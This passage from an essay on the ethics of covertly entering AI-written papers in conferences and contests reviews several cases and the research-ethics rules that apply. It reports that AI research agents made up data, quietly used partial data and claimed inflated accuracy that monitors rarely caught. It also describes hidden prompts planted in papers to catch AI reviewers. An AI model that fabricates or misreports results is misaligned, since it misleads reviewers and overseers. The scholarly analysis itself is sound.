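Autoscience's view that origin should not disqualify a result implies that a human author who loses to a better machine-made paper has lost fairly. This is a strong reply for research conferences, which exist to spread useful findings, because readers gain nothing from a worse paper just because a person wrote it. The reply is much weaker for a contest meant to encourage beginners or reward human skill. Entrants in such a contest have agreed to compete with one another, and someone who secretly enters a machine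 changes those terms. If the machine's entry wins the only first prize, a human entrant is certain to lose out unless the demonstrator gives the prize up in time for the runner-up to receive it.

### Errors that reviewers cannot see

Secrecy can also make the review worse. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested The AI Scientist-v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a puzzle so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. A hidden rule labelled each row of coloured shapes "accept" or "reject". In one experiment the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, which limited the expected accuracy of an honest method to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 still reported 95% and sometimes 100%, according to Undark.

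The likely explanation is that both systems sometimes made up their own data, or used only part of the data they had, and didn't say so in the finished paper. They also chose which experiments to report partly from the test results, which makes a method look better than it is.

Luo and colleagues then used a language model to look for such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the system's logs and code. Human reviewers might do better or worse. But a reviewer who believes that a person ran the experiments has no reason to ask for an AI system's logs, so secrecy keeps reviewers from getting the evidence that would help most. This seems a more serious objection than the one about hours, because it concerns whether reviewers could do their job at all.

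This criticism applies unevenly to Autoscience, which built Carl, and Intology, which built Zochi. Luo and colleagues did not test either system, and they note that people check both systems' work at three stages. Autoscience said that it had reviewed every line of Carl's code, rerun the experiments and had outside researchers verify the work at a hackathon. Intology says that it checked its ACL paper. Human researchers also pick flattering results, and reviewers often miss it. Little harm reaches the scientific record if the people running the demonstration have checked the work thoroughly or withdraw it before publication. The danger is that others will copy the demonstration without checking their work.

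### Trust

Reviewers and editors assume many things they never check, such as that the authors exist and that the experiments took place. Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib (2016), in *Questioning the ethics of John Bohannon's hoaxes and stings in the context of science publishing*, argue that stings abuse this trust. In 2013 Bohannon, a science journalist, sent versions of a fake cancer paper by invented authors to 304 journals. Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib object that he made false declarations when submitting, wasted the editors' time and never apologised. They add that a scientist who did the same to a big publisher would probably face a ban, and it seems wrong to hold journalists to a looser standard. They also worry that others will copy him.

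Only part of this carries over to the ICLR papers. Zochi and Carl ran real experiments, and Zhou is a real person, but the reviewers were wrong about who had done the research. Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib later gave the defence some help by complaining, in 2022, that the leading bodies on publication ethics, including the Committee on Publication Ethics, had never explicitly called hoaxes and stings unethical. A demonstrator can say that no clear rule forbade what they did, though that is a weak defence against people who say they would have refused.

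Scientists disagree about what hoaxes do to trust. Siebert and Schreven (2019), in *Protean Uses of Trust*, interviewed 28 scientists and journal editors in British biomedicine and found that people appealed to trust in arguing both for and against hoaxes. One editor wanted many more such tests. Another interviewee asked how else anyone could find out that the system worked badly, since editors would hardly admit it.

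Both sides have a point, because they mean different kinds of trust. The public trusts reviewers to catch bad work, and if reviewers don't, people are better off knowing that their trust is misplaced. Reviewers trust authors to be honest with them, and a covert demonstration damages some of that trust to test whether the public's trust is justified. The organisers' approval doesn't fully prevent this damage. When the organisers of NeurIPS hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who were using AI, some researchers said that this also eroded trust, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

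Some of Siebert and Schreven's interviewees accepted a hoax done once but did not want it repeated. That is sensible for AI papers too. People learned something new from the first acceptance at a workshop, but they would learn very little from the twentieth, which would take just as many hours to review. Repeated submissions would also make reviewers more suspicious. If reviewers start checking whether authors are real, the researchers who suffer most will be those with few publications, little presence online and no famous university behind them, because they will have to prove that they exist. They would include real researchers who resemble Bohannon's invented authors, whom he gave African names and institutions because he thought a lack of information about them online would look less suspicious.

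Luo and colleagues also warn that each announced acceptance of an AI-made paper shows unscrupulous researchers that they can pad their CVs with such papers under their own names. Demonstrators can answer that these researchers would have found this out anyway, and that a public warning gives conferences time to prepare. That is probably right about the first few announcements, which gives demonstrators a reason to keep their tests small. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) recommends submitting only a small sample of AI-made papers, with permission.

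Even Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib would allow a sting as a last resort. They cite an investigation in which reporters for the journal Science posed as graduate students to expose agencies in China that sold authorship of scientific papers. Those agencies would never have agreed to an inspection, but ICLR had agreed to one for Sakana's papers that same spring. Intology and Autoscience can therefore hardly say secrecy was their only option.

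## The case for hiding entries only with the organisers' permission

Ashwinee Panda complained that Intology and Autoscience gave workshop organisers no chance to refuse. That objection leaves room for a middle position, in which a demonstrator may hide an entry's origin from the judges if someone with authority over the venue agrees beforehand. The demonstrator must also undo the harm afterwards as far as possible, normally by withdrawing the entry, returning any prize and telling the judges what happened.

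This position accepts the argument from realism as a reason to keep the secret from the judges, but not from the organisers. Because the organisers know about the test, they can cap the number of entries, keep a place free for a human entrant and stop the test if something goes wrong. They also know how many entries the demonstrator made, so the demonstrator can't hide failures.

### The AI Scientist at ICLR

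The best-documented example is the test of The AI Scientist that Sakana AI ran in early 2025 with academics at the University of British Columbia and Oxford. They chose an ICLR workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), which collects cases where deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, did not work as hoped. Yamada and colleagues report that the team got permission from the workshop's organisers, the ICLR leadership and the University of British Columbia's ethics board.

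The team and the organisers settled on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers, according to Sakana AI. The team picked three of about forty ideas that The AI Scientist had proposed, ran the system several times on each idea, and submitted the best paper for each without editing it. The three papers went into a pool of 43.

The organisers then told reviewers, in ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines* (2025), that three of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but did not say which. Reviewers who did not want to read such papers could email the organisers by 11 February, more than two weeks before reviews were due, to have their papers reassigned. The organisers called it "possible, though unlikely" that a reviewer would be assigned one. For someone with three papers assigned at random, the chance was about one in five.

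The team also decided in advance to withdraw all three papers after the reviews, whatever the scores. It did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for it. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* (2025) lists the scores.

| Subject of the paper | Scores out of 10 | Average | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to help a neural network combine familiar parts in new ways | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 | Above the average acceptance threshold, withdrawn before a final decision |
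| How image classifiers for crop pests cope with changing conditions | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 | Too low for acceptance, withdrawn |
| How wrong labels in training data affect a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | Too low for acceptance, withdrawn |

The highest-scoring paper reported that its idea had failed, which suited the workshop. Its reviewers liked the clear account of the failure but wanted a better reason for expecting the idea to work. One reviewer gave the pest paper 7 and asked for more references. Another gave it 3 and objected that it claimed to study real-world farms without testing anything on them. The team also gave it 3 by workshop standards in its own assessment, printed in *The AI Scientist-v2*.

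The workshop never formally accepted any of the papers, although people often say that it accepted one, and the team has sometimes said so too. The organisers skipped the final decision because they knew that the team would withdraw the paper. Sakana AI acknowledged in 2025 that the organisers could in theory have rejected it. Yamada and colleagues reported in Nature in 2026 that the organisers would in all likelihood have accepted it. That is easy to believe, since the paper was in the top 45% at a workshop that accepted 70%. But it is a judgement about a paper that the organisers knew was AI-made, and no decision depended on it.

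The withdrawal protected other authors, because the paper never took up a place. The team also presented the project at the workshop, where any reviewers who attended could ask about it. But the reviewers had already spent time on the test. At two to four hours each, the nine reviews took 18 to 36 hours, compared with 10 to 20 for Intology's five. Sakana also got publicity from the test, much as Intology did, and ended its announcement with a link to its job openings. Asking permission didn't save the reviewers time or make the test less useful to the company, but it meant that the organisers had agreed to the use of reviewers' time and each reviewer could decline to take part.

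### Informed or consenting

Press reports have overstated the reviewers' agreement. TechCrunch wrote that Sakana had "obtained the peer reviewers' consent", but Yamada and colleagues claim only that the organisers informed the reviewers and let them opt out. *The AI Scientist-v2* suggests in one sentence that reviewers learned of the experiment after they had finished, but contradicts this elsewhere, and the February deadline in the organisers' notice shows that they were told before then.

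A reviewer who did nothing therefore counted as willing. Some surely were, but others may never have seen the notice, which came near the end of a page of instructions, below the advice on how to write a review. Even a few opt-out emails would show that some people had read it, but the Nature article doesn't give the number who opted out. "Notice with a right to refuse" describes the arrangement better than "consent", though it was still much more than Intology's reviewers got.

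The team was stricter about printing the reviews. It asked the three reviewers of the highest-scoring paper for permission. Two agreed, and the team left out the third's review because that reviewer never replied. It had therefore treated silence as consent to take part, but not as consent to publication. The difference is defensible, because printing what someone wrote in confidence exposes them more than sending them one unusual paper does. But it also shows that the team could ask reviewers individually when it thought the matter serious enough.

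### The Jiangsu contest

Fu Changyi's test in the 2023 Jiangsu science-fiction contest shows that permission alone can be a weak safeguard. Shen Yang had Fu's permission to enter the AI-written story, but neither Yu nor Language Log mentions an ethics board, a warning to the judges or a plan to withdraw the story if it won. Yu still lists the story as a second-prize winner.

The contest awarded six grand prizes, 14 first prizes, 18 second prizes and 27 third prizes. If those numbers were fixed in advance, the story kept the best third-prize winner from getting a second prize and another entrant from getting a third. Neither lost much, and Fu could have prevented both losses by adding a nineteenth second prize after the judges voted.

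Fu was also badly placed to look after anyone else's interests, because he was running the experiment himself. The press later named two of the judges and reported how they had rated the story, whereas the ICLR reviewers stayed anonymous. An organiser can agree to run an experiment, but it is much less clear that he can accept embarrassment on his colleagues' behalf. The Jiangsu test meets the middle position's first condition, getting permission, but apparently not its second, undoing the harm.

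### Shah's planted errors

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a larger test with organisers' approval. It raised the same ethical problem, because reviewers spent time on a paper that was not what it seemed, although the test did not involve AI-made work. Shah's slides, in the material from Khuong and colleagues, describe an experiment at a leading AI conference sometime between 2022 and 2024. The researchers wrote a paper and made three variants of it, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. They put the errors in the main text so that reviewers who skipped the appendix could still catch them. The conference's programme chairs collaborated, an ethics board approved the test beforehand, and the test produced 79 reviews. The slides do not mention any warning to the reviewers.

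Few reviewers noticed the errors. Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reported from a talk by Shah that 54 reviewers made no comment on the faulty part, 19 believed it was sound and one thought it looked "really fishy". These figures add up to 74, and Makkuni attaches them to the variant with the most blatant error, whereas the slides give 79 reviews for the whole experiment. The exact count is therefore uncertain, but the result is fairly clear. If 73 of the 79 either missed the error or endorsed it, at most seven (about 9%) can have questioned it, even allowing for one reviewer who seems to have done both.

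The researchers also gave the variants to GPT-4, a 2023 language model. It consistently found one error, sometimes found a second when they directed it to the right passage, and never found the third. Shah warns against generalising too far from the experiment, which is sensible because all three variants came from one paper.

This was a better-designed test of vigilance than any of the AI submissions, because Shah knew exactly what was wrong with each variant. A reviewer who approved the faulty part had clearly made a mistake, whereas an AI-made paper may deserve the approval it gets.

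The experiment also counters the claim that institutions will never let anyone expose their failings, because the chairs of a major conference helped with a test that was quite likely to embarrass them. However, Shah's slides do not name the conference. Anonymity probably makes organisers easier to persuade, and readers still learn how carefully reviewers at such conferences check papers. But readers cannot tell which conference needs to improve, which a demonstrator acting in the public interest would usually want them to know.

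Permission also allowed a far bigger burden on reviewers than the start-ups imposed. At two to four hours each, 79 reviews would take 158 to 316 hours. The knowledge gained was arguably worth that time, but the people who made that judgement did not do the reviewing.

### Who can agree for a volunteer

Organisers decide which papers are reviewed, and volunteer reviewers agree to read what they are sent, so organisers can plausibly accept an extra paper on the reviewers' behalf. That doesn't mean they can also agree to make a reviewer the subject of a study, or to let a company use the reviewer's verdict in its advertising. A firm that tests its staff with fake scam emails has a better excuse, because it pays them for their time and can put such tests in their contracts, while workshop organisers rarely pay reviewers or have contracts with them.

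Some conferences already deceive their reviewers without asking anyone else. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to review other people's papers and bans them from using AI to do it. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, the organisers hid text in the papers they sent out that told any AI system to include telltale phrases in its review. They caught about 2% of authors and rejected their papers. The organisers' authority is fairly clear here because they were enforcing their own rule. It is weaker when the test serves an outside company and the reviewers have done nothing wrong.

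The ICML case also suggests that organisers should decide, before they approve a demonstration, never to hold a reviewer's mistake against the reviewer. Someone who gives an AI-made paper a high score has broken no rule, and may well be right about the paper.

The Transmitter reported objections to a similar trap at NeurIPS. These objections show that not every reviewer regards the organisers' decisions as their own.

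Conferences could deal with much of this when they recruit reviewers. They could ask each person whether they would accept an occasional approved test during the coming year, and test only those who agree. These reviewers would have consented for themselves, but would not know when a test was happening or what it was about. This would work for planted errors as well as AI-made papers. But reviewers who agree may be more curious about AI, or more confident in their reviewing, than those who refuse. ICBINB's opt-out carried the same risk, though probably to a lesser degree, because most people stick with the default.

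The other entrants are a simpler case. Organisers already decide who gets the places, so they can speak on that point for the people who submitted the other 40 ICBINB papers. The promise to withdraw the AI papers also left those entrants with little to lose. The remaining risk was that a reviewer who knew about the test would mistake a clumsy human paper for an AI one.

### When organisers refuse

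Yamada and colleagues state that they submitted only to ICBINB. Sakana had also asked Panda's workshop, which refused. The refusal did little to hinder Sakana, because another workshop at the same conference agreed.

Requiring the organisers' permission is meaningless unless a refusal is final at that venue. If a demonstrator asks, is refused and submits anyway, the deception is worse than if they had never asked. A refusal also doesn't show that the organisers have something to hide, since they may be running a workshop with too few reviewers to take on papers that nobody intends to publish.

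Permission is also necessary at a conference like ICLR, because authors must disclose their use of AI and only the organisers can waive that rule.

Demonstrators should report refusals as they should report failed attempts. If nine workshops decline and the tenth agrees, the result applies only to the tenth, and readers need to know about the nine refusals to judge how typical it is. Publishing the refusals would also put some pressure on institutions that don't allow testing, without deceiving them. The pressure would be modest, since a refusal can have innocent reasons.

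The case for requiring permission is persuasive for ordinary contests, workshops and conferences, whose organisers mostly want good judging and can decide in good faith. But a rule without exceptions would also protect a publisher that prints anything for a fee, because it will never approve a test of its standards.

### Whether permission favours easy venues

Organisers who agree to a test may also run the kind of venue where AI does well. Neither ICBINB nor the Jiangsu contest was very selective. The ICBINB organisers told reviewers that the experiment fitted the workshop's theme of disappointing results, a theme that suits an AI system whose idea has failed. Sakana AI replies that it chose ICBINB for its unusually broad scope, and that science suffers when nobody publishes negative results. Both points are reasonable, but they don't change how selective the workshop was.

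Still, people who submit AI work without permission can also choose easy venues, and they have more to choose from. Sakana AI points out that another group had sent partly AI-written papers to an ICLR track for very short papers that was meant to be inclusive. The track accepted them even though its reviewers had, on average, recommended rejection. Sakana AI's team also reviewed The AI Scientist's three papers by the standards of ICLR's main conference and concluded that none was good enough, so a lack of permission wasn't what kept them out of it.

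The best evidence against requiring permission is Intology's paper at ACL, which was apparently submitted without the organisers' agreement. None of the approved tests involved submitting an AI-made paper to such a selective venue. It is unknown whether ACL would have refused permission, but Shah's experiment suggests that it might not have, because a leading conference agreed to something potentially more embarrassing.

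A bigger problem with permission is that the organisers can end up knowing too much. At ICBINB, the people who would have made the final decision knew about the experiment, so they could not have judged the paper blind. In Jiangsu, the organiser may have voted. Ideally, the person who approves a test would take no part in the judging. ICLR's leadership could have kept the list of AI-made papers to itself and told the workshop organisers only that there were three. The organisers could then have made a real decision on each paper before the team withdrew it, though someone outside the workshop would have had to handle the reviewers who opted out.

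## When research-ethics rules allow judges to be deceived

Workshop organisers decide whether to allow an AI-made paper. If someone at a university submits one as a test, an ethics board may also have to approve the test, but only if it counts as research on people. Universities have disagreed about whether reviewers become research subjects when someone secretly studies how they do their ordinary job.

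Two university research-ethics boards working under the same federal regulation disagreed about whether people who had been deceived were research subjects. Portland State University's board decided in 2018 that journal editors and reviewers who had received hoax papers were research subjects. About two years later, the University of Minnesota's board decided that software developers who had received deliberately flawed code did not qualify.

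### Who counts as a subject

That regulation is the Common Rule, part 46 of title 45 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the current wording as *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains and studies information by interacting with the person or changing their surroundings. A living person is also a human subject if a researcher obtains or uses private information that can be traced to them.

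Sending someone a paper and collecting their review seems to count as interaction, which includes any communication between researcher and subject. This is true even if the reviewer is anonymous, because identity matters only when the researcher relies on private information.

The words "about whom" are harder to apply. Boards commonly rely on them to exclude studies that ask people only for facts about something else. For example, a researcher who asks a factory manager how many machines the factory has is learning about the factory. One could argue that a reviewer's score of 6 out of 10 for an AI-made paper is likewise information about the paper.

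That argument works better when a demonstration tests the AI's ability than when it tests reviewers' vigilance. In a test of ability, the reviewer is an expert giving an opinion, and only the paper is under study. In a test of vigilance, the finding is that the reviewer failed to notice something, which seems to be information about the reviewer. A university researcher who tells a board that the study is only about the AI, and later tells the press that reviewers were fooled, has given the board a misleading description.

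The Common Rule also excludes journalism and some scholarship when they focus directly on the individuals they describe. A professor investigating one corrupt editor could use this exclusion. It wouldn't cover a hoax meant to show how a whole field judges papers, because its purpose is to generalise beyond the editors it fooled.

### When a board can waive consent

Counting reviewers as subjects does not rule out deceiving them. A board may waive consent altogether if the study meets these conditions, which HHS lists in section 116(f)(3):

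- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If it uses information that identifies people, the researchers could not practicably do without the identities.
- The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards.

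Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests.

A board can alter consent instead of waiving it. The subjects still agree to take part, but the researchers leave out some of what they would normally explain, such as the study's exact purpose. An alteration would suit a blind test in which each reviewer was warned beforehand and agreed to take part. An American board would probably have had to treat ICBINB's opt-out as a waiver, because nobody asked each reviewer to agree.

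The Common Rule exempts some mild experiments with adults from full board review. These "benign behavioral interventions" include having people solve puzzles under different noise conditions. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. The researcher must also either keep the subjects unidentifiable, show that disclosing their answers would not damage them, or have a board check the privacy arrangements. The federal advisory committee SACHRP wrote in *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that the exemption is for research where a board's review would probably add little protection.

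If the experiment involves deception, the exemption applies only when the subjects have agreed beforehand to be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purposes of the research. A fully covert test can't meet this condition. If a conference's reviewers agreed each year to an occasional hidden test, the test could probably qualify, provided a few hours spent reading a paper counts as brief.

All these provisions protect research subjects. A human author who loses a place to an AI-made paper is not a subject, because the researcher obtains no information about them. A board applying only the waiver conditions could therefore approve a test that keeps another author from being published. Under the rule's general criteria for approval, boards should also not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so they may have to ignore the risk that other people will copy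 a successful demonstration.

### Professional codes and Canada's rules

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective method without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when the person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data.

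The right to withdraw data would cause problems for a covert demonstration. A study of 500 people can lose one participant without much trouble, but when a paper has only three reviews, its acceptance may depend on one of them. A demonstrator who followed the psychologists' standard would have to let an annoyed reviewer withdraw the most important evidence. The standard doesn't bind computer scientists, and it is stricter on this point than the Common Rule.

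Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement applies at institutions that receive money from the country's three federal research agencies. It defines participants as people whose data or responses to a researcher's "interventions, stimuli or questions" are relevant to the research question. This definition covers reviewers more clearly than the American one because it doesn't require the information to be about them. A Canadian board may approve a study without prior consent on conditions much like the American ones, including that the risk is minimal and that asking first is impracticable. Researchers must also debrief people and let them withdraw their data whenever this is possible, practicable and appropriate. The University of British Columbia's board approved the test of The AI Scientist under this policy.

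The Canadian policy also lets researchers do critical inquiry, meaning research that critically examines an organisation or a social practice, without the organisation's permission. If they involve its members without that permission, they must tell those members about foreseeable risks. So a Canadian board could let someone study a badly run journal against the publisher's wishes, but the editors and reviewers would keep their individual protections.

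Professional associations can enforce such codes even when no university objects. In the 1980s William Epstein, a social-work researcher, sent social-work journals versions of a fictitious study, some reporting that the treatment had worked and others that it hadn't. John Schuerman, who edited one of the journals, complained to the National Association of Social Workers that Epstein had deceived editors and had not obtained their consent. The association took up the complaint but dropped the charge in 1989. Its decision didn't establish whether the test was ethical, so later hoaxers had no clear precedent.

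### Portland State and the hoax papers

Peter Boghossian, an assistant professor of philosophy at Portland State, wrote hoax papers with Helen Pluckrose and James Lindsay and sent them to journals in fields such as gender studies. Nobody asked the university's research-ethics board for approval beforehand. After the Wall Street Journal exposed the project on 2 October 2018, Mark McLellan, the vice president for research, referred it to the board to decide whether it had needed approval.

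The board's letters are confidential, according to PSU Vanguard's *Research misconduct findings for hoax articles prompt disciplinary review*, but Boghossian released some of them. His co-authors quote them in Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019), an angry defence of the project. The board met on 14 December and found that the project was research because it was a systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge. It also found the editors and reviewers were human subjects, because the authors had communicated with them to collect data about them.

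On 21 December McLellan told Boghossian that he had clearly violated "the policies of your employer", and barred him from research on human subjects until he completed training. Boghossian had not completed it by the following July. McLellan then banned him from both human-subjects and sponsored research until he did, and warned that he might be fired if he did more research of either kind, according to The College Fix's *Portland State bans professor from research for getting 'grievance studies' hoaxes published*.

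A separate inquiry examined whether Boghossian had fabricated data. In November 2018, its committee unanimously called the data in a paper about dog parks an unambiguous fabrication. But the university eventually cleared him of fabrication and plagiarism, according to TheBlaze's *Prof who exposed 'biased academic left with fake studies' barred from research* (2019). The remaining violation was that he had failed to seek the board's approval.

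Boghossian's defenders raised several objections to the ruling. The Oregon Association of Scholars, for example, argued in The College Fix's *Scholars blast Portland State for discipline against professor for 'stress-testing' publishing standards* that reviewers and editors had never counted as research subjects. Even if that was the custom, the definition of a research subject contains no exception for academics, as Florence Ashley, then a law student specialising in bioethics, pointed out in University Affairs' *Even an academic hoax needs ethics approval*. Ashley added that a researcher who doubts whether the rule applies can ask the board. That seems right, and asking would have taken Boghossian very little effort.

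Lindsay and Pluckrose also objected that nobody can audit journals after warning them. The free-speech organisation FIRE argued in *'Sokal Squared' hoax paper prof facing discipline for not having research reviewed* that the approval process would at least have forced the authors to warn editors that fake papers were coming. This overlooks that boards could waive consent in 2018, as they can now, for studies that would not work if the subjects knew.

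Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, gives a more persuasive defence in *An exposé of lax publishing standards is not research misconduct* (2019). He consulted experts on human-subjects research, most of whom thought that the hoax had needed approval, but also that most boards would have granted it and waived consent. He concluded that Boghossian's failure was minor and inadvertent, and deserved no more than a correction and some training. The experts did not have to rule on an actual application, though the board approval for Nihar Shah's planted-error test gives their prediction some support. But Shah did not name the conference, whereas Boghossian and his co-authors named the journals they had fooled, so a board might have concluded that the editors' embarrassment exceeded minimal risk.

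### Minnesota and the Linux patches

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and developers known as maintainers check it before accepting it. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used anonymous Gmail addresses to send maintainers three patches that appeared to fix small problems but contained hidden flaws. The maintainers accepted none of them.

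The researchers described the work in a paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. Its programme committee later published a frank account of the review (IEEE S&P, 2021). Four reviewers had rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed it up.

When one of the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, other security researchers objected, and four of them wrote to the conference. *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* argued that the maintainers were human subjects and that there was no sign that an ethics board had approved the study. The conference chairs then asked the researchers to check with their university's board, though the experiment had ended months earlier. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research and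 so was outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper.

In April 2021, patches from another project by the same group revived the dispute, and the committee read the documents that the board had received. It concluded that the researchers had not given the board enough detail about the experiment, so the board's decision is weak evidence of how it would have treated the real study. The committee's members could not agree on whether the maintainers were research subjects.

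The committee did agree that the study violated the Menlo Report, a 2012 set of US principles for research on computer systems. These principles also cover people whom a study affects without making them its subjects, so the committee could find fault without settling who counted as a subject. It objected to the deception, the lack of a debriefing and the risk of putting bugs into important software. It also thought an experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

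Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, banned the whole university from contributing. The department suspended the research, then called the project "inappropriately designed" and apologised in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The researchers, Kangjie Lu, Qiushi Wu and Aditya Pakki, had already apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), which explained that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches. But they could have asked one senior developer who then took no part in reviewing.

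Developers spent far more time dealing with the loss of trust than with the three patches. The open letter mentions 190 other patches from the university, all from separate projects, that developers were reverting and checking again. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the Linux Foundation's advisory board thanked for helping. Some of this work was the maintainers' own choice, since they could have checked less. But they had learned that the university's researchers sometimes lied to them, and they could not tell which patches had been submitted honestly. A conference that discovers a secret AI-made paper from a laboratory might likewise feel it has to recheck that laboratory's other papers.

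### Zurich and the Reddit comments

Researchers at the University of Zurich consulted an ethics committee before testing whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Users post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and give an award called a delta to anyone who changes their view. This makes them judges of a sort, and the researchers used their deltas to measure how persuasive the AI was.

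In April 2024 the ethics committee of the university's arts and social sciences faculty reviewed the plan and called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their method better, to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The committee had no power to stop the study, because Swiss law requires approval for research on diseases and the human body but not for research on online argument.

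Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without disclosing this. Some were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a second AI system guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the argument to them. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers admitted breaking that rule and said the importance of the subject justified it.

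The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in late April and complained to the university. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that blocking publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company was making formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and have researchers consult the communities beforehand.

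This was worse than sending a workshop an AI-made paper, because reviewers expect to judge strangers' work, while people who discuss their beliefs in a forum don't expect a machine to study their past posts and invent a trauma to persuade them. The case is still relevant to covert demonstrations because the committee had identified the problem with the platform's rules in advance, and the study went ahead without a solution. A demonstrator at an American university would have risked more by ignoring a review board, because American boards can refuse approval outright.

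None of these universities' boards approved a fully covert test after seeing a full description of it. Portland State's board ruled on a project that was already over, Minnesota's ruled on an incomplete description, and Zurich's committee could only advise.

### A covert AI paper under the Common Rule

Suppose a professor at an American university uses a federal grant to test an AI system that writes papers. She sends one of its papers to a selective conference under her own name, without telling the organisers or the four reviewers that an AI wrote it. She plans to withdraw it before the final decisions and then publish what happened. The table shows how her plan would fare.

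| Test under the Common Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule apply to the project? | Yes | A federal grant pays for it |
| Is it research? | Probably | She wants to draw general conclusions, though from one paper |
| Are the reviewers subjects? | Yes for vigilance, doubtful for ability | The reviews are information about the reviewers only if she studies how they judged |
| Is it exempt as a mild intervention? | No | The reviewers did not agree beforehand to be misled |
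| Is the risk minimal? | Probably | Reading a weak or odd paper is a normal part of reviewing |
| Is it impracticable without a waiver? | Arguable | It depends on what she wants to learn |
| Does she need to identify anyone? | No | She never learns the reviewers' names |
| Are rights and welfare safe? | Arguable | The reviewers lose 8 to 16 hours and can't refuse |
| Will the reviewers hear about it afterwards? | Only with the organisers' help | She has no way to contact anonymous reviewers herself |

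The practicability test is easier to pass when a study measures reviewers' vigilance than when it measures the AI's ability. A researcher who wants to know whether unsuspecting reviewers notice an AI-made paper can't tell them that one is coming. If she only wants to know whether the paper is good, she could pay experts to assess it openly, and a board should ask why she doesn't. Calling the study a test of the AI's ability makes it easier to argue that the reviewers aren't subjects, but if the board decides that they are, the same description makes the waiver harder to justify.

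The complaint about consent falls under the condition on rights and welfare, whose wording supports two readings. A board might treat reviewing as routine work and accept that reviewers lose a few hours, or it could take the ICLR objections seriously and decide that volunteers are entitled to choose whose research they help, a choice the waiver would remove. Her case is weaker if the conference requires authors to disclose AI use, as ICLR does, because the board would then be approving a false or missing declaration to the organisers.

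Demonstrators rarely mention the practical difficulty of debriefing. The professor would need the organisers to forward a letter to the reviewers, and the organisers might be too angry to do so. She could rely on press coverage instead, but a reviewer might miss it or not realise that they had read the paper in question. If she had asked the organisers beforehand, she could have arranged for them to forward the letter.

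The waiver conditions don't explicitly require the organisers' permission. They concern the consent of subjects, and the organisers are subjects only if the professor also studies their behaviour. A review board could therefore approve a fully covert test if she protected the reviewers' anonymity, had a question that couldn't be answered without secrecy, and had a reliable way to tell the reviewers afterwards. The board would also have to find that the expected knowledge justified the risks, which is harder to argue each time the test is repeated. Most of the covert demonstrations announced so far would probably have failed the debriefing requirement.

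### Why a company may face no board

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it normally doesn't cover a company that pays for its own test of a paper-writing AI. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of medical products, but they don't apply to peer review. The Common Rule also allows stricter state laws. Maryland extends the federal protections to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it. Most states have no such general law.

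In a well-known example from 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts nearly 700,000 users saw in order to study their moods. Two of the researchers had links to Cornell University, but the university's review board decided that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment and the academics had only worked with the results. When the study appeared in 2014, the journal that published it issued a statement of concern about consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

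The Common Rule did not require Intology and Autoscience to consult anyone before sending AI-made papers to ICLR workshops, unless they were using federal money. Sakana AI's test went to an ethics board because university researchers took part. A start-up that wants an outside opinion can pay a commercial ethics board to review its study.

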